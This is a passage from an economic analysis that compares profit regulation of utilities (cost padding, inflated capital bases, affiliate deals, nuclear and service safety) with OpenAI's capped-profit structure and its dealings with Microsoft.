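If the reply is right, regulation let a few utilities keep very expensive coal contracts, rather than making every utility a slightly careless buyer. That is still cost padding, since an owner who was paying for the coal would have tried much harder to get out of the contract. But when an unusually expensive contract expires, the price tends to fall under any kind of regulation, so the 12% is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical figure.

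### Health insurers and the 80% rule

The clearest evidence comes from American health insurance, where a profit cap took effect on a known date and affected some companies much more than others. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims in the individual and small-employer markets, and 85% in the large-employer market. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers.

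Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $80 in claims. If it bargains harder with hospitals and cuts claims to $79, it has to refund the $1 and gains nothing. Over a longer period it ends up worse off, because to stay at the limit it has to lower premiums by $1.25 for each dollar it saves on claims, which shrinks its margin by 25 cents. By comparison, a utility with a three-year lag keeps 18% of a permanent saving.

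*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) measured how insurers responded to a rule that set a minimum share of premiums they had to spend on claims. The researchers used yearly accounts from 2005 to 2013 and grouped insurers by the share they had spent on claims in the five years before the rule. They compared insurers below the minimum with those already above it and with nonprofits, which were exempt.

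In the individual market, the insurers that had been below the minimum raised the share they spent on claims by about 7 percentage points, almost enough to reach it. They could do this by cutting premiums, which was the purpose of the rule, or by spending more on claims. According to the study's 2018 draft, their claims rose about 5% in the first year and 11% by the third, relative to the level expected from past trends and other insurers' claims. The three-year average was about 7%, with a likely range of 1% to 13%. Premiums dipped slightly at first, then returned to about what they would have been without the rule.

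In the market for employers' policies, claims rose by about 2%, but this estimate is too imprecise to mean much. The data combined small and large employers, which have different thresholds, and most of those insurers were already closer to compliance.

Insurers refunded over $1 billion for 2011 and about a third as much for 2013. The government cited the refunds, and the higher share of premiums going to care, as signs of success, but refunds also fall when insurers let their costs rise.

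Other parts of the law, such as the requirement to cover young adults on their parents' policies, took effect at about the same time. They could have produced this result only if they affected low-spending insurers much more than the others. Relabeling administrative costs as claims isn't the explanation either, because those costs fell by far less than claims rose.

It is less clear that the extra spending was wasteful. Cicala and colleagues don't say whether the rule made people better or worse off. Insurers may have bargained less with hospitals, but they may also have paid a larger part of each patient's bill, which patients would welcome. Cicala and colleagues do show that the cap moved money away from insurers without giving it to the people who paid the premiums. Most of the money went to patients' care and to the doctors and hospitals that provided it.

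### A saved dollar at OpenAI

Something similar could happen at a capped AI developer, because the residual reaches the nonprofit only if the company doesn't spend it first.

Under OpenAI's cap, unlike a utility's, a saved dollar would go entirely to the holders of capped returns if the company never paid them up to the cap, and entirely to the nonprofit if it did. Before the outcome is known, the holders' expected share of that dollar depends on how likely each outcome is.

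The hypothetical observer from 2019 gave OpenAI a 9% chance of distributing $100 billion and a 1% chance of distributing $10 trillion, with capped claims of $250 billion. One more dollar to distribute would go to the capped holders in the first case and to the nonprofit in the second, so the capped holders would get 90% of that dollar's expected value. The nonprofit would still get about nine-tenths of the company's total expected value. A cap can therefore take most of a company's value away from investors and still leave them nearly all the benefit of a small saving.

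A capped company still has a reason to save money while its profits are below the cap. Alchian and Kessel wrote that their predictions hold only for a company that is already earning its limit. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year while its cap was in force, so each dollar it saved was one less that it had to raise. Its high spending in those years is not evidence that the cap caused padding, since many uncapped start-ups also spend freely.

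But the objection gets weaker as a capped developer becomes more profitable. While the developer is short of cash, it depends on investors who want it to keep costs down. Once it is very profitable, it no longer needs their money, and if their capped returns are secure, they no longer care what it spends. Investors who are paid early, which at OpenAI were the first-round investors, would lose interest first.

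An escalator raises the investors' targets, which gives them a reason to care about costs for longer. The nonprofit gets more careful spending but a smaller residual.

### The nonprofit's board as the last check

Above the cap, only the nonprofit gains from a saving. OpenAI's board was responsible for protecting the nonprofit's interest, but the rule that kept most directors from holding a financial stake also meant that they would not personally gain from savings. Alchian and Kessel thought that their analysis applied to nonprofits "with almost identical results", since the people who run a nonprofit cannot keep its surplus.

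Directors can care about a saving for other reasons. A billion dollars would pay for a lot of medical research or cash for poor families, and a board that took the nonprofit's purpose seriously would want to spend it that way. But OpenAI's mission was also to develop AGI safely. While a utility commissioner has no reason to believe that a thick carpet serves the public, an OpenAI director could sincerely believe that another research team did, and would often have had no way to check.

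Utility commissions are not very good at checking operating costs, but they have expert staff, and consumer advocates can demand documents and cross-examine the company's witnesses. Nobody had that role at OpenAI. The people who would eventually benefit from the nonprofit's spending did not know they would, and could not take part in any hearing.

### Pay, research teams and computing power

Pay is the most obvious place for padding in an AI company. OpenAI capped what employees could earn from their profit units but not their salaries or bonuses. An employee whose units had reached their limit would gain nothing from further growth, so the company would have to offer cash to keep them. Once profits passed the cap, all that cash would come out of the residual.

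OpenAI's board would have found it hard to refuse its staff's demands, because the company might have been worth very little if they had left for Microsoft in November 2023. A utility is less exposed to this threat because much of its value is in physical assets such as power stations.

National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) reports that current and former employees received about 26% of OpenAI's stock in the October 2025 conversion. That stake was worth roughly $130 billion at the valuation of about $500 billion. If the employees' target was $150 billion, the cap would soon have affected them, and pressure for cash pay might have come within a year or two. The article also mentions a tenfold limit on employees' units, although it says elsewhere that OpenAI never published the limits.

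The available pay figures don't show whether the cap had any effect. Recruiters quoted by National Law Review put equity packages for senior AI leaders at growing private companies at $4 million to $15 million, and at nearly $30 million for some at large public companies. These ranges don't separate OpenAI from its uncapped rivals. Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret, because the cap could raise cash pay without any padding. A capped unit is worth less than an ordinary share in an equally promising company, so OpenAI might have had to pay more in cash just to match a rival's total offer.

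Developers might also hire more staff than they need, since a research director has the same reasons as a utility manager to want a bigger department. Competition limits this in a company that could fall behind, but a developer with a comfortable lead could afford several departments it didn't need.

Computing power may be a modern perk comparable to thick office carpet. National Law Review describes access to it as an emerging part of pay at AI companies, alongside salary, bonus and stock. It lists rental prices for one Nvidia H100 chip from $1.38 to $11.01 an hour. At those prices, a researcher who runs 100 of them all year uses $1.2 million to $9.6 million worth of computing.

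Most of that computing is probably useful. But a researcher also gains status and publications from a large allocation, and will naturally think their own project deserves one. The same goes for a chief executive who wants to build the largest model in the world. The rental price of computing is public, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a particular experiment was worth running, since even a failed one may have been a reasonable bet. In this respect computing resembles coal more than gas. A board would have trouble finding this kind of waste even if it looked.

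The same percentage of padding would also do more damage at a developer than at a utility. Suppose a developer has already paid its investors in full and has annual revenue of $120 billion. If it needs to spend $100 billion, the nonprofit receives the remaining $20 billion. Padding those costs by 5% would take $5 billion a year from the nonprofit, a quarter of what it would have received. For the electricity company with a revenue requirement of $450 million, a 5% rise in operating costs adds $15 million, or about 3%, to its customers' bills.

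## Inflating the capital base and trading with affiliates

Cost padding wastes money that would otherwise go to a utility's customers or, at OpenAI, to the nonprofit. The owners of a capped company would usually rather have that money themselves, and they can get it without breaking the cap. They can overstate the capital on which the cap allows a return, or take their profit at a second, uncapped company that sells to the capped one or buys from it.

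### Capital that nobody supplied

Suppose the electricity company with an 8% allowed return buys a plant for $100 million and records it at $130 million. If the commission accepts that figure, the company can earn an extra $2.4 million in the first year on $30 million it never spent. It also collects depreciation on the $30 million, so over the life of the plant customers repay that amount to investors who never supplied it.

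Shareholders gain far more from overstating the rate base than from overinvesting. Real capital earns them only the difference between *s* and *r*, whereas imaginary capital earns them all of *s*, because there are no investors behind it who require a return. If *s* is 8% and *r* is 7%, then, leaving depreciation aside, a real plant costing $30 million brings shareholders a surplus of $300,000 a year, and an imaginary one brings them $2.4 million. Overstating the rate base is profitable even when *s* equals *r*, so a commission that sets the return perfectly still has to check the accounts.

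Under a multiple cap, each dollar of overstated investment raises the investor's target by the full multiple. On Microsoft's 2023 terms, an investor who supplied $400 million but was credited with $1 billion would have added $3.6 billion to its target, though OpenAI would have had to do extremely well to pay it.

### Victorian gas shares

Britain's Gasworks Clauses Act of 1847 limited a gas company's dividends to 10% of its paid-up capital a year, unless the company's own Act set another rate. Customers could ask a local court to appoint an accountant, and the court could order a lower price if profits were above the limit. The companies responded by increasing their nominal capital, the total face value of their shares.

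They could do this just by choosing whom to sell shares to. If investors accepted a 5% return from a safe gas company, a £100 share paying £10 a year was worth about £200. Suppose a company needed £100,000 for new pipes.

| | Sells shares to the public at £200 | Offers shares to its own shareholders at £100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money raised | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| New shares | 500 | 1,000 |
| Added nominal capital | £50,000 | £100,000 |
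| Added dividends allowed per year | £5,000 | £10,000 |

The company gets the same pipes whether it sells new shares at face value or at market value. If it sells them to its existing shareholders at face value, they pay £100,000 for shares worth £200,000, and gas customers pay up to £5,000 a year more for as long as the company exists.

Selling shares at face value was legal and raised real money, so an accountant would have found nothing wrong in the books. In the 1870s Parliament began requiring gas companies to auction new shares, and in many companies' Acts it replaced the fixed limit with a sliding scale. Members of Parliament evidently thought the practice was worth stopping, but that doesn't show how much it had added to gas bills.

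### Buying from a company with the same owners

An affiliate transaction is a purchase or sale between a capped firm and a company that shares its owners or managers. Suppose the electricity company needs transformers that would cost $50 million on the open market. Its owners also own a transformer factory, which charges the company $60 million. The owners make an extra $10 million at the factory, where no commission limits their profit. The electricity company then adds $60 million to its rate base, so the owners also earn 8% on the overcharge, while the company's accounts show an ordinary 8% return.

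The affiliate can also be a customer. Suppose the electricity company's owners also own a steel mill. If the company sells the mill $20 million of power for $15 million, the mill's profit rises by $5 million and the company's other customers pay the remaining $5 million.

Let *a* be the share that an owner receives of an extra dollar of profit at the capped company, and *b* the share they receive at the affiliate. Each dollar of overcharging moves a dollar of profit from the first company to the second, so:

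Owner's gain per dollar overcharged = b − a

Someone who owns all of two uncapped companies gains nothing when one overcharges the other, because *a* and *b* are both 1. If the overcharged company is at its profit cap, *a* falls to 0 and the owner keeps the whole dollar. Overcharging can also be profitable without a cap. A person who owns 30% of an uncapped company and all of its supplier gains 70 cents of each dollar overcharged, at the expense of the company's other shareholders.

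### AT&T and Western Electric

AT&T's local telephone companies bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T also owned. State commissions limited what the telephone companies could earn, but not what Western could. The local companies also paid AT&T a fee, for a time 4.5% of their gross revenue, for the use of telephone instruments and for technical and financial help.

The US Supreme Court was at first reluctant to let commissions question such payments. In 1923 it overruled Missouri's commission, which had refused to count 55% of Southwestern Bell's fee as a cost. The justices saw no sign of bad faith and thought paying the fee was a business judgment for the company's directors to make.

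In *Smith v. Illinois Bell*, a lower court had accepted Western's prices after comparing them with those of other manufacturers. The Supreme Court held in 1930 that this comparison wasn't enough, because Western was "virtually the manufacturing department" of the Bell system. The lower court also had to determine Western's profit on sales to Bell companies, and how much of that profit was included in the costs that Illinois Bell wanted customers to cover. A factory with guaranteed orders from most of the country's telephone companies could charge less than its rivals and still make an excessive profit. Illinois Bell lost when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1934, but mainly because it had claimed too much depreciation.

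The Federal Communications Commission then investigated the whole Bell system. Commissioner Paul Walker criticized Western's prices in a 1938 draft report, but the final report in 1939 was milder. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western from AT&T. It argued that high equipment prices increased the investment on which the telephone companies could earn a return, so that the overcharge paid AT&T twice, as in the transformer example. AT&T kept Western under a 1956 settlement, and no court ever ruled on whether the prices had been too high.

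### Holding companies and their fees

The evidence against electricity holding companies is stronger. By the late 1920s, a few of these companies controlled most of the private electricity industry in the United States, often through several layers of other companies. They sold management, engineering, construction and financial services to their own utilities. A state commission could regulate the local utility but usually had no power over a parent company in New York or Chicago.

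A Federal Trade Commission investigation from 1928 to 1935 found that holding companies had charged their utilities much more for services than the services cost. It also found that they had raised the recorded value of utility property, in some cases by selling it from one affiliate to another at a higher price. In the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, Congress complained of "excessive charges for services, construction work, equipment, and materials" and of securities issued on fictitious asset values. The Act limited what affiliated service companies could charge and led to the breakup of most of the large holding-company systems.

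Howard Hopson, the manager who ran the Associated Gas and Electric system, gained the most from it. He took money out through service companies that he and his family owned. A jury convicted him of mail fraud in 1940.

Some fees paid for real help. A small-town utility could not employ its own dam engineers, and a large parent could often borrow more cheaply. But it was hard to tell a fair charge from an unfair one when the same people controlled both companies. In 1932 the Supreme Court held that the commission could demand evidence that the price a Kansas gas distributor paid its affiliated pipeline was reasonable, because the two companies had not bargained at arm's length.

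### How much of Microsoft's investment was computing power?

Computing power is OpenAI's biggest expense, and for years Microsoft was both its main supplier of computing and its biggest capped investor. Microsoft could therefore have engaged in both kinds of gaming, by paying for its capped claim with overvalued computing or by making money on sales that the cap didn't cover. There is much better evidence that it had these opportunities than that it used them.

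Some of Microsoft's investment took the form of computing. The Information reported in *Free Rent*, which draws on internal Microsoft data, that the $1 billion deal of 2019 included a lot of credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so OpenAI could rent servers to train its models almost for free. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, cited unnamed people familiar with the 2023 deal, who said that by that November Microsoft had sent only a fraction of the $10 billion as cash and that a significant portion was in the form of cloud computing, divided into installments. Nobody has published the exact split between cash and computing for either deal.

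The split between cash and computing matters less than it seems to. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. It found that the partnerships required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. An investor who provides $1 billion in cash on that condition has in effect provided much of it as computing.

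But $1 billion of computing at list prices may be worth much less than $1 billion. Trial emails about Microsoft's 2016 deal with OpenAI, which predates OpenAI's profit cap, show how large the gap could be. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, Azure's list price for an hour on a graphics processor was $1.15, and OpenAI paid $0.24. OpenAI was to get $60 million of services for $10 million, and Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal. If that loss is the cost of the services minus OpenAI's payment, Microsoft expected to spend about $25 million, or 42% of the list price. Amazon had given OpenAI a similar discount in the earlier deal that Microsoft wanted to replace, providing $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to a Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found.

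Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft had made its whole 2019 investment in credits valued at list prices, and that the 2016 ratios still applied. Its target was $20 billion.

| Way of valuing the credits | Value | Target as a multiple of that value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List price | $1,000 million | 20 |
| Microsoft's expected cost | $417 million | 48 |
| Price OpenAI paid per hour | $209 million | 96 |

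Nothing published shows that Microsoft valued its credits this way. The FTC's evidence suggests otherwise, since cloud companies gave their AI partners some discounts that were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. Google, for example, advertised about 56% off some AI machines for customers who committed for three years. If each credited dollar bought computing at a similar discount, the base may not have been inflated. But the FTC's staff did not study what other large customers negotiated in private, and they combined or anonymized much of what the companies told them, so their finding doesn't establish how Microsoft valued its credits. On balance, the evidence weighs against inflated credits at OpenAI but doesn't rule them out.

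Even at a fair price, an investor risks less by supplying computing than by supplying cash. One cloud company told the FTC that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could resell the machines' time or use it internally. The formula for the lowest multiple an investor can accept, M = (1 + r)^T / p, assumed that the investor lost the full amount whenever the company failed. If each credited dollar really costs the investor only *c*, the formula becomes:

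M = c × (1 + r)^T / p

If a 20-times cap is just acceptable to an investor who supplies cash, an investor who supplies credits that cost it 42 cents on the dollar needs a multiple of only about 8 on the same terms. A nonprofit negotiating a cap should therefore ask what the investment costs the investor, as well as what it would cost to buy the same thing elsewhere.

### Microsoft's income outside the cap

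Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had three sources of income from its partnership with OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra lists them as payments for Azure, a profit share and a return on equity. Microsoft also received a license, which was exclusive for years, to build and sell products from OpenAI's technology. Its cloud sales and its own AI products did not count toward its $92 billion cap.

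Microsoft's incentive to overcharge depended on its share of OpenAI's next dollar of profit. The table applies the b − a formula to Siegler's percentages, ignoring the early investors who were due to be paid before Microsoft and treating Azure as wholly owned by Microsoft.

| Microsoft's position | Share of OpenAI's next dollar of profit | Gain from overcharging by $1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capped, still recovering its investment | 75% | 25 cents |
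| Capped, between that point and its target | 49% | 51 cents |
| Capped, target paid in full | 0% | $1 |
| Since October 2025, as an ordinary shareholder | 27% | 73 cents |

The cap would have given Microsoft the most reason to overcharge OpenAI once OpenAI was very rich, which never happened. While the cap was in force, Microsoft had less reason to overcharge than it has now, because it still stood to receive a large share of OpenAI's future profits.

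To overcharge OpenAI, Microsoft needed the ability as well as a reason. Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019, so OpenAI could not easily take its business elsewhere. OpenAI's leaders also may not always have bargained hard. In February 2021, during talks about another investment, Sam Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". That could reflect weak bargaining, or just the way chief executives write to investors.

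Microsoft's results so far don't look like those of a supplier overcharging a captive customer. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had made about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership by March 2025. He put its total OpenAI-related spending, including data centers and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026. GeekWire, which covered the testimony, also cites a report that OpenAI-related revenue was over $30 billion from 2023 to 2025, counting server rentals, Microsoft's own Copilot products and shared revenue. These figures cover different periods, and many of the data centers will earn money for years, so they don't show that Microsoft has lost money, only that most of any profits from supplying OpenAI are still to come.

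The license is harder to value. Nadella described each of the three deals as having a technology component and an investment component, which Microsoft negotiated together. An investor who would otherwise insist on a cap of ten times its money might accept six times if it also gets a cheap license. The cap then looks modest because the investor gets part of its return through the license, which isn't capped. Microsoft's multiple fell from 20 to 6. OpenAI's better prospects could explain the whole drop, but so could a more valuable license, and the contracts don't price the license separately.

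In an extreme case, a license could let an investor escape the cap entirely. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Nadella said that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." If Microsoft had hired most of the staff and used its rights to the technology, the nonprofit would still have been entitled to OpenAI's returns above the caps, but OpenAI would have had little left to sell.

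### The Azure commitment and the revenue share

OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services as part of the October 2025 restructuring, according to Fortune. A 5% overcharge on those services would bring Microsoft $12.5 billion, nearly as much as the $13 billion it had invested by 2023. No source suggests that Microsoft is overcharging. Even at fair prices, a profit margin of 37% would earn Microsoft $92 billion, the same as its old target.

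This commitment can't have been a way around the profit cap, since the same deal ended the cap. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud service, so it now has an alternative if Azure's prices are too high.

The revenue share is the closest modern equivalent of the fee AT&T charged its telephone companies. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz. Because the payment is based on revenue rather than profit, Microsoft gets paid even while OpenAI loses money. For the third quarter of 2026, 20% of all OpenAI's revenue would have been $2 billion.

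OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but with a limit on the total. Outlook Business reports that the limit is $38 billion, citing The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the deal. OpenAI would reach that limit after $190 billion of revenue, if the count starts from zero. The Information reported in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* that without a limit, the payments could have come to $135 billion through 2030 if OpenAI met its long-term revenue goals.

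Until October 2025, then, Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits was capped, but its share of revenue apparently was not. Since April 2026, the revenue share has been capped and the claim on profits has not. An investor with capped profits and an uncapped revenue share can collect more from the revenue share than from profits, and $135 billion would have been well above Microsoft's original target. The payments may still have been a fair price for what Microsoft provided, but even if they were, money paid out as a share of revenue never reaches the residual.

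### Sam Altman's other companies

Managers can have interests on both sides of a contract too. Weiss cites press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with several companies in which Altman had a stake. They included Helion, a nuclear fusion company he chaired, and Reddit, in which he was a minority shareholder.

In 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. For a manager in that position, *a* is 0 with or without a profit cap. If he owned 5% of a supplier and OpenAI overpaid it by $100 million, his stake would gain about $5 million and he would lose nothing at OpenAI. A cap on investors' returns neither creates nor removes this incentive to overpay.

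No published source shows that OpenAI overpaid any of these companies. When it announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, OpenAI said its chief operating officer had led the talks and its independent directors had approved the deal. More details may come out if OpenAI lists its shares. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects OpenAI's confidential IPO filing to bring closer scrutiny of its related-party transactions and Altman's investments.

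The FTC's staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law. No court or regulator appears to have found that Microsoft or any of Altman's companies overcharged OpenAI.

### Does trade at market prices weaken a cap?

Weiss argues that profit caps are often easy to get around, even when every price is fair. A cap can serve its safety purpose only if investors are mainly after money and get most of it through their capped claims. Weiss doubts that this is true of the large technology companies that fund AI developers, since these companies also want early access to new models and more demand for their own products. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial goals above strategic ones.

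Weiss also notes that deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. This figure probably overstates how typical such investors are, because it counts everyone's money in those deals, and Microsoft's $10 billion investment that January must account for a good part of it. But a profit cap would be meant for the companies that need the most money, and few investors other than a handful of technology giants can supply that much.

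Buying from Microsoft at market prices doesn't reduce the nonprofit's money, provided that someone can tell what the market price is. OpenAI has to buy computing from somebody, and if Microsoft charges what Amazon would have charged, OpenAI's costs are the same and so is the residual. But Cicala found that regulators struggled to determine the market price of coal, and a supercomputer that Microsoft built exclusively for OpenAI has no exact equivalent on the market.

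The reply doesn't answer Weiss's point about safety. Suppose Microsoft has already received its full target, and releasing a risky new model would lead OpenAI to buy another $10 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft would gain nothing more from its capped claim, but it would earn $3 billion on the computing if it charged the ordinary market price at a 30% margin. An investor that also supplies a developer can still gain when the developer does more, even if its share of the profits is limited.

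An outside supplier would also like to sell more computing, so the question is how much influence the investor has. Microsoft had an effective veto over major decisions, although Wetter testified that it had never rejected a request for approval. It had the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI. According to the FTC, one person also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Microsoft therefore had more opportunity than a chip seller with no shares to push OpenAI to take a particular risk, though none of this shows that it did.

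Investors become suppliers even when there is no profit cap to evade. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, which never had a cap, and Anthropic committed to spending billions of dollars on their clouds. In February 2026, months after OpenAI's cap had ended, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to increase its spending on Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years. Developers need computing and cloud companies want customers, which is enough to explain such deals. But such a deal would weaken a future cap, whatever the parties' reasons for making it.

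## Does a profit cap make a firm more careful?

OpenAI wanted its cap both to share the gains and to make investors and employees more cautious. In a description of its structure that Weiss quotes, the company hoped they would balance "commerciality with safety and sustainability, rather than focusing on pure profit-maximization". As Weiss reconstructs the reasoning, most people will give up some money to protect others, but only up to a point. An investor might accept a safety delay that costs them $1 million but fight one that costs them $1 billion. They have less reason to fight if a cap means that no delay can cost them that much.

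A profit cap can make a firm more careful only if its owners care about money, the cap changes what they expect to receive, and they have some influence over safety decisions. An investor like Microsoft, which also profits from selling computing power, may care more about other things than about its capped claim. Even an investor who cares only about the capped claim won't always become more careful.

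### A safety feature that might not pay

Weiss imagines a start-up with two equal owners, who expect to sell it for $100 million. One owner's payout is capped, with any excess going to a nonprofit, while the other's is uncapped. The managers propose a safety feature that would benefit the public, which either owner can veto. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, because it might cost more than it saves.

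On average, the feature adds $5 million to the company's value. The uncapped owner expects to gain half of that and so supports the feature. Whether the capped owner supports it depends on the cap.

| Cap | Payout without the feature | Payout if it raises the price | Payout if it lowers the price | Expected change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
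| $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $60 million | $45 million | +$2.5 million |

With a $500 million cap, the owner will never reach the limit and behaves like an uncapped owner. With a $5 million cap, the owner receives $5 million whatever happens, so even slight concern for the public is enough for them to support the feature. A $50 million cap causes a problem because it equals what the owner would receive without the feature. If the feature succeeds, the extra $10 million goes to the nonprofit, but if it fails, the owner loses $5 million. Unless they care enough about the public to accept that risk, they will veto a feature that is good for both the company and society.

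Lenders are cautious for the same reason, since they get the same repayment however well the borrower does. But in Weiss's example, adding the safety feature is the gamble. A lot of safety work is more like insurance, in that the firm spends money now to avoid a rare loss later.

Suppose instead that the company will sell for $110 million if nothing goes wrong, but has a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worth $10 million. The average is still $100 million. Extra testing would rule out the accident, but its cost would lower the sale price to $98 million. The uncapped owner's expected payout would fall from $50 million to $49 million, so they refuse the testing. With a $50 million cap, the owner's expected payout would rise from $45.5 million to $49 million, so they want it.

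The same $50 million cap can make an owner block one safety measure and insist on another. A cap close to the expected payout makes the owner avoid financial risk. This helps the public only when the safer choice for the public is also safer for the company's finances.

### How much danger capped investors would accept

The decision that OpenAI's cap was meant to influence was whether to release a dangerous system. Suppose that a release would let the company distribute $1 trillion over its life if it went well, and nothing if it ended in disaster. The capped claims total $275 billion. Investors who care only about their payout will favor the release as long as the chance of disaster is below:

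1 − (payout without the release / payout if the release succeeds)

| What the company would distribute without the release | Highest chance of disaster that capped holders accept | Highest chance that uncapped owners accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | 93% | 98% |
| $100 billion | 64% | 90% |
| $200 billion | 27% | 80% |
| $275 billion | 0% | 72.5% |

These figures are far too high for real investors, who would also suffer in a disaster. But they show that the cap changes little while the company is far from being able to pay its capped holders in full. OpenAI lost money throughout the years it had a cap and had rivals close behind, so its investors were probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

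The cap also gave the nonprofit a reason to favor the release. In the bottom row, the nonprofit's residual is $725 billion if the release succeeds and zero without it. OpenAI's directors could not keep that money, which should have made it easier for them to refuse the release. But a director who thought about how much good $725 billion could do might have accepted a small chance of disaster.

### The people with influence

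In November 2023, OpenAI's owners showed that they could overrule its board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls the employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because they had large stakes in the company's future profits and supplied things it could not do without. When the board fired Sam Altman, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The board rehired Altman within days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left.

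The employees had a lot of money at stake. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' equity and considered valuing it at zero. After Altman returned, a sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The employees were still far below their cap, so they gained from the whole increase.

It is hard to know how much the money mattered. Many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than the board, and it isn't clear that the firing was about the safety of any product. The episode does show that owners can have a lot of influence without holding board seats. According to the chapter, people on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable company to a risky one. An employee who had reached the cap would be in much the same position, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have done so.

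A cap also can't prevent mistakes. Weiss points out that companies release unsafe products from failure to notice a danger as well as from greed, and that outside directors often understand the technology less well than the founders do. If the danger lies deep inside a weapons system that chooses its own targets, a founder with a large financial stake might spot it when a disinterested director would not.

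### Nuclear reactors with and without profit regulation

The best utility evidence on profit and safety comes from nuclear power. Starting in the late 1990s, the restructuring that made American power stations compete led utilities to sell almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and no commission limited their profits. Some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money. If profit regulation makes a company more careful, these reactors should have become more dangerous after they were sold.

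*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that utilities had sold with those that stayed under regulation, before and after the sales, and found that the sold reactors became safer, if anything. They had fewer fires and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction. The safety regulator took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and their workers received less radiation. The sold reactors also ran more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that their operating performance rose by 10%, mainly because outages were shorter.

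In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that the same incentive explains both results. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes 3 cents on each kilowatt-hour, a month's shutdown costs about $22 million, on top of any repairs. An owner who bears that loss has more reason to prevent the malfunctions that cause it than a utility that can recover its costs from customers.

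However, the improvement in safety may not be real. When Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods, the effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responds to their criticisms, but a result that depends on two years is fragile. Even Lei and Tsai's results show no sign that ending profit regulation made the reactors less safe.

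None of these studies could measure the risk of a meltdown, which matters most and is the closest parallel to an AI catastrophe. They counted smaller events and assumed that these correlate with the risk of a large one. Hausman also stresses that the explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Owners have too little incentive of their own to avoid a catastrophe because their liability for one is limited. An owner who expects to close a plant soon also has little future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

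An AI developer would have a similar incentive to be careful only if unsafe behavior cost it a lot of revenue, because a regulator withdrew its model or customers left. Even then, a tight cap could weaken the incentive, since investors who were sure to reach their limit would lose nothing if the model went offline.

### Service quality under price caps

Service quality is another way to test this. A price cap lets a company keep more of its savings than rate-of-return regulation does, including any savings from answering repair calls slowly. If a weaker profit motive makes companies take better care of customers, quality should have fallen when regulators switched to price caps.

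Caps sometimes made utilities more careful. *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (Brown and Sappington, 2023) reviews studies of price caps and similar schemes for electricity networks. In the United States, power cuts lasted longer under these schemes between 1993 and 1999, except where they penalized poor service. In Britain, service quality rose after the government privatized the networks and capped their prices. A later British study also found better quality when the rules rewarded it directly.

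American telephone companies had mixed results too. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) found that customers under the newer schemes got new lines faster, reported fewer faults and were more satisfied. But the companies missed more promised installation dates and took longer to fix reported problems. An earlier review, Sappington's *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (2003), also found that some aspects of service improved and others got worse.

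In the electricity studies, a direct penalty for bad service seems to have mattered more than whether the company could keep its savings. That is encouraging for harms that a regulator can count. Power cuts happen often enough for a regulator to set a yearly target and fine a network that misses it, but catastrophes caused by AI developers would be too rare for a yearly target to work.

### A smaller prize and the race to build AI

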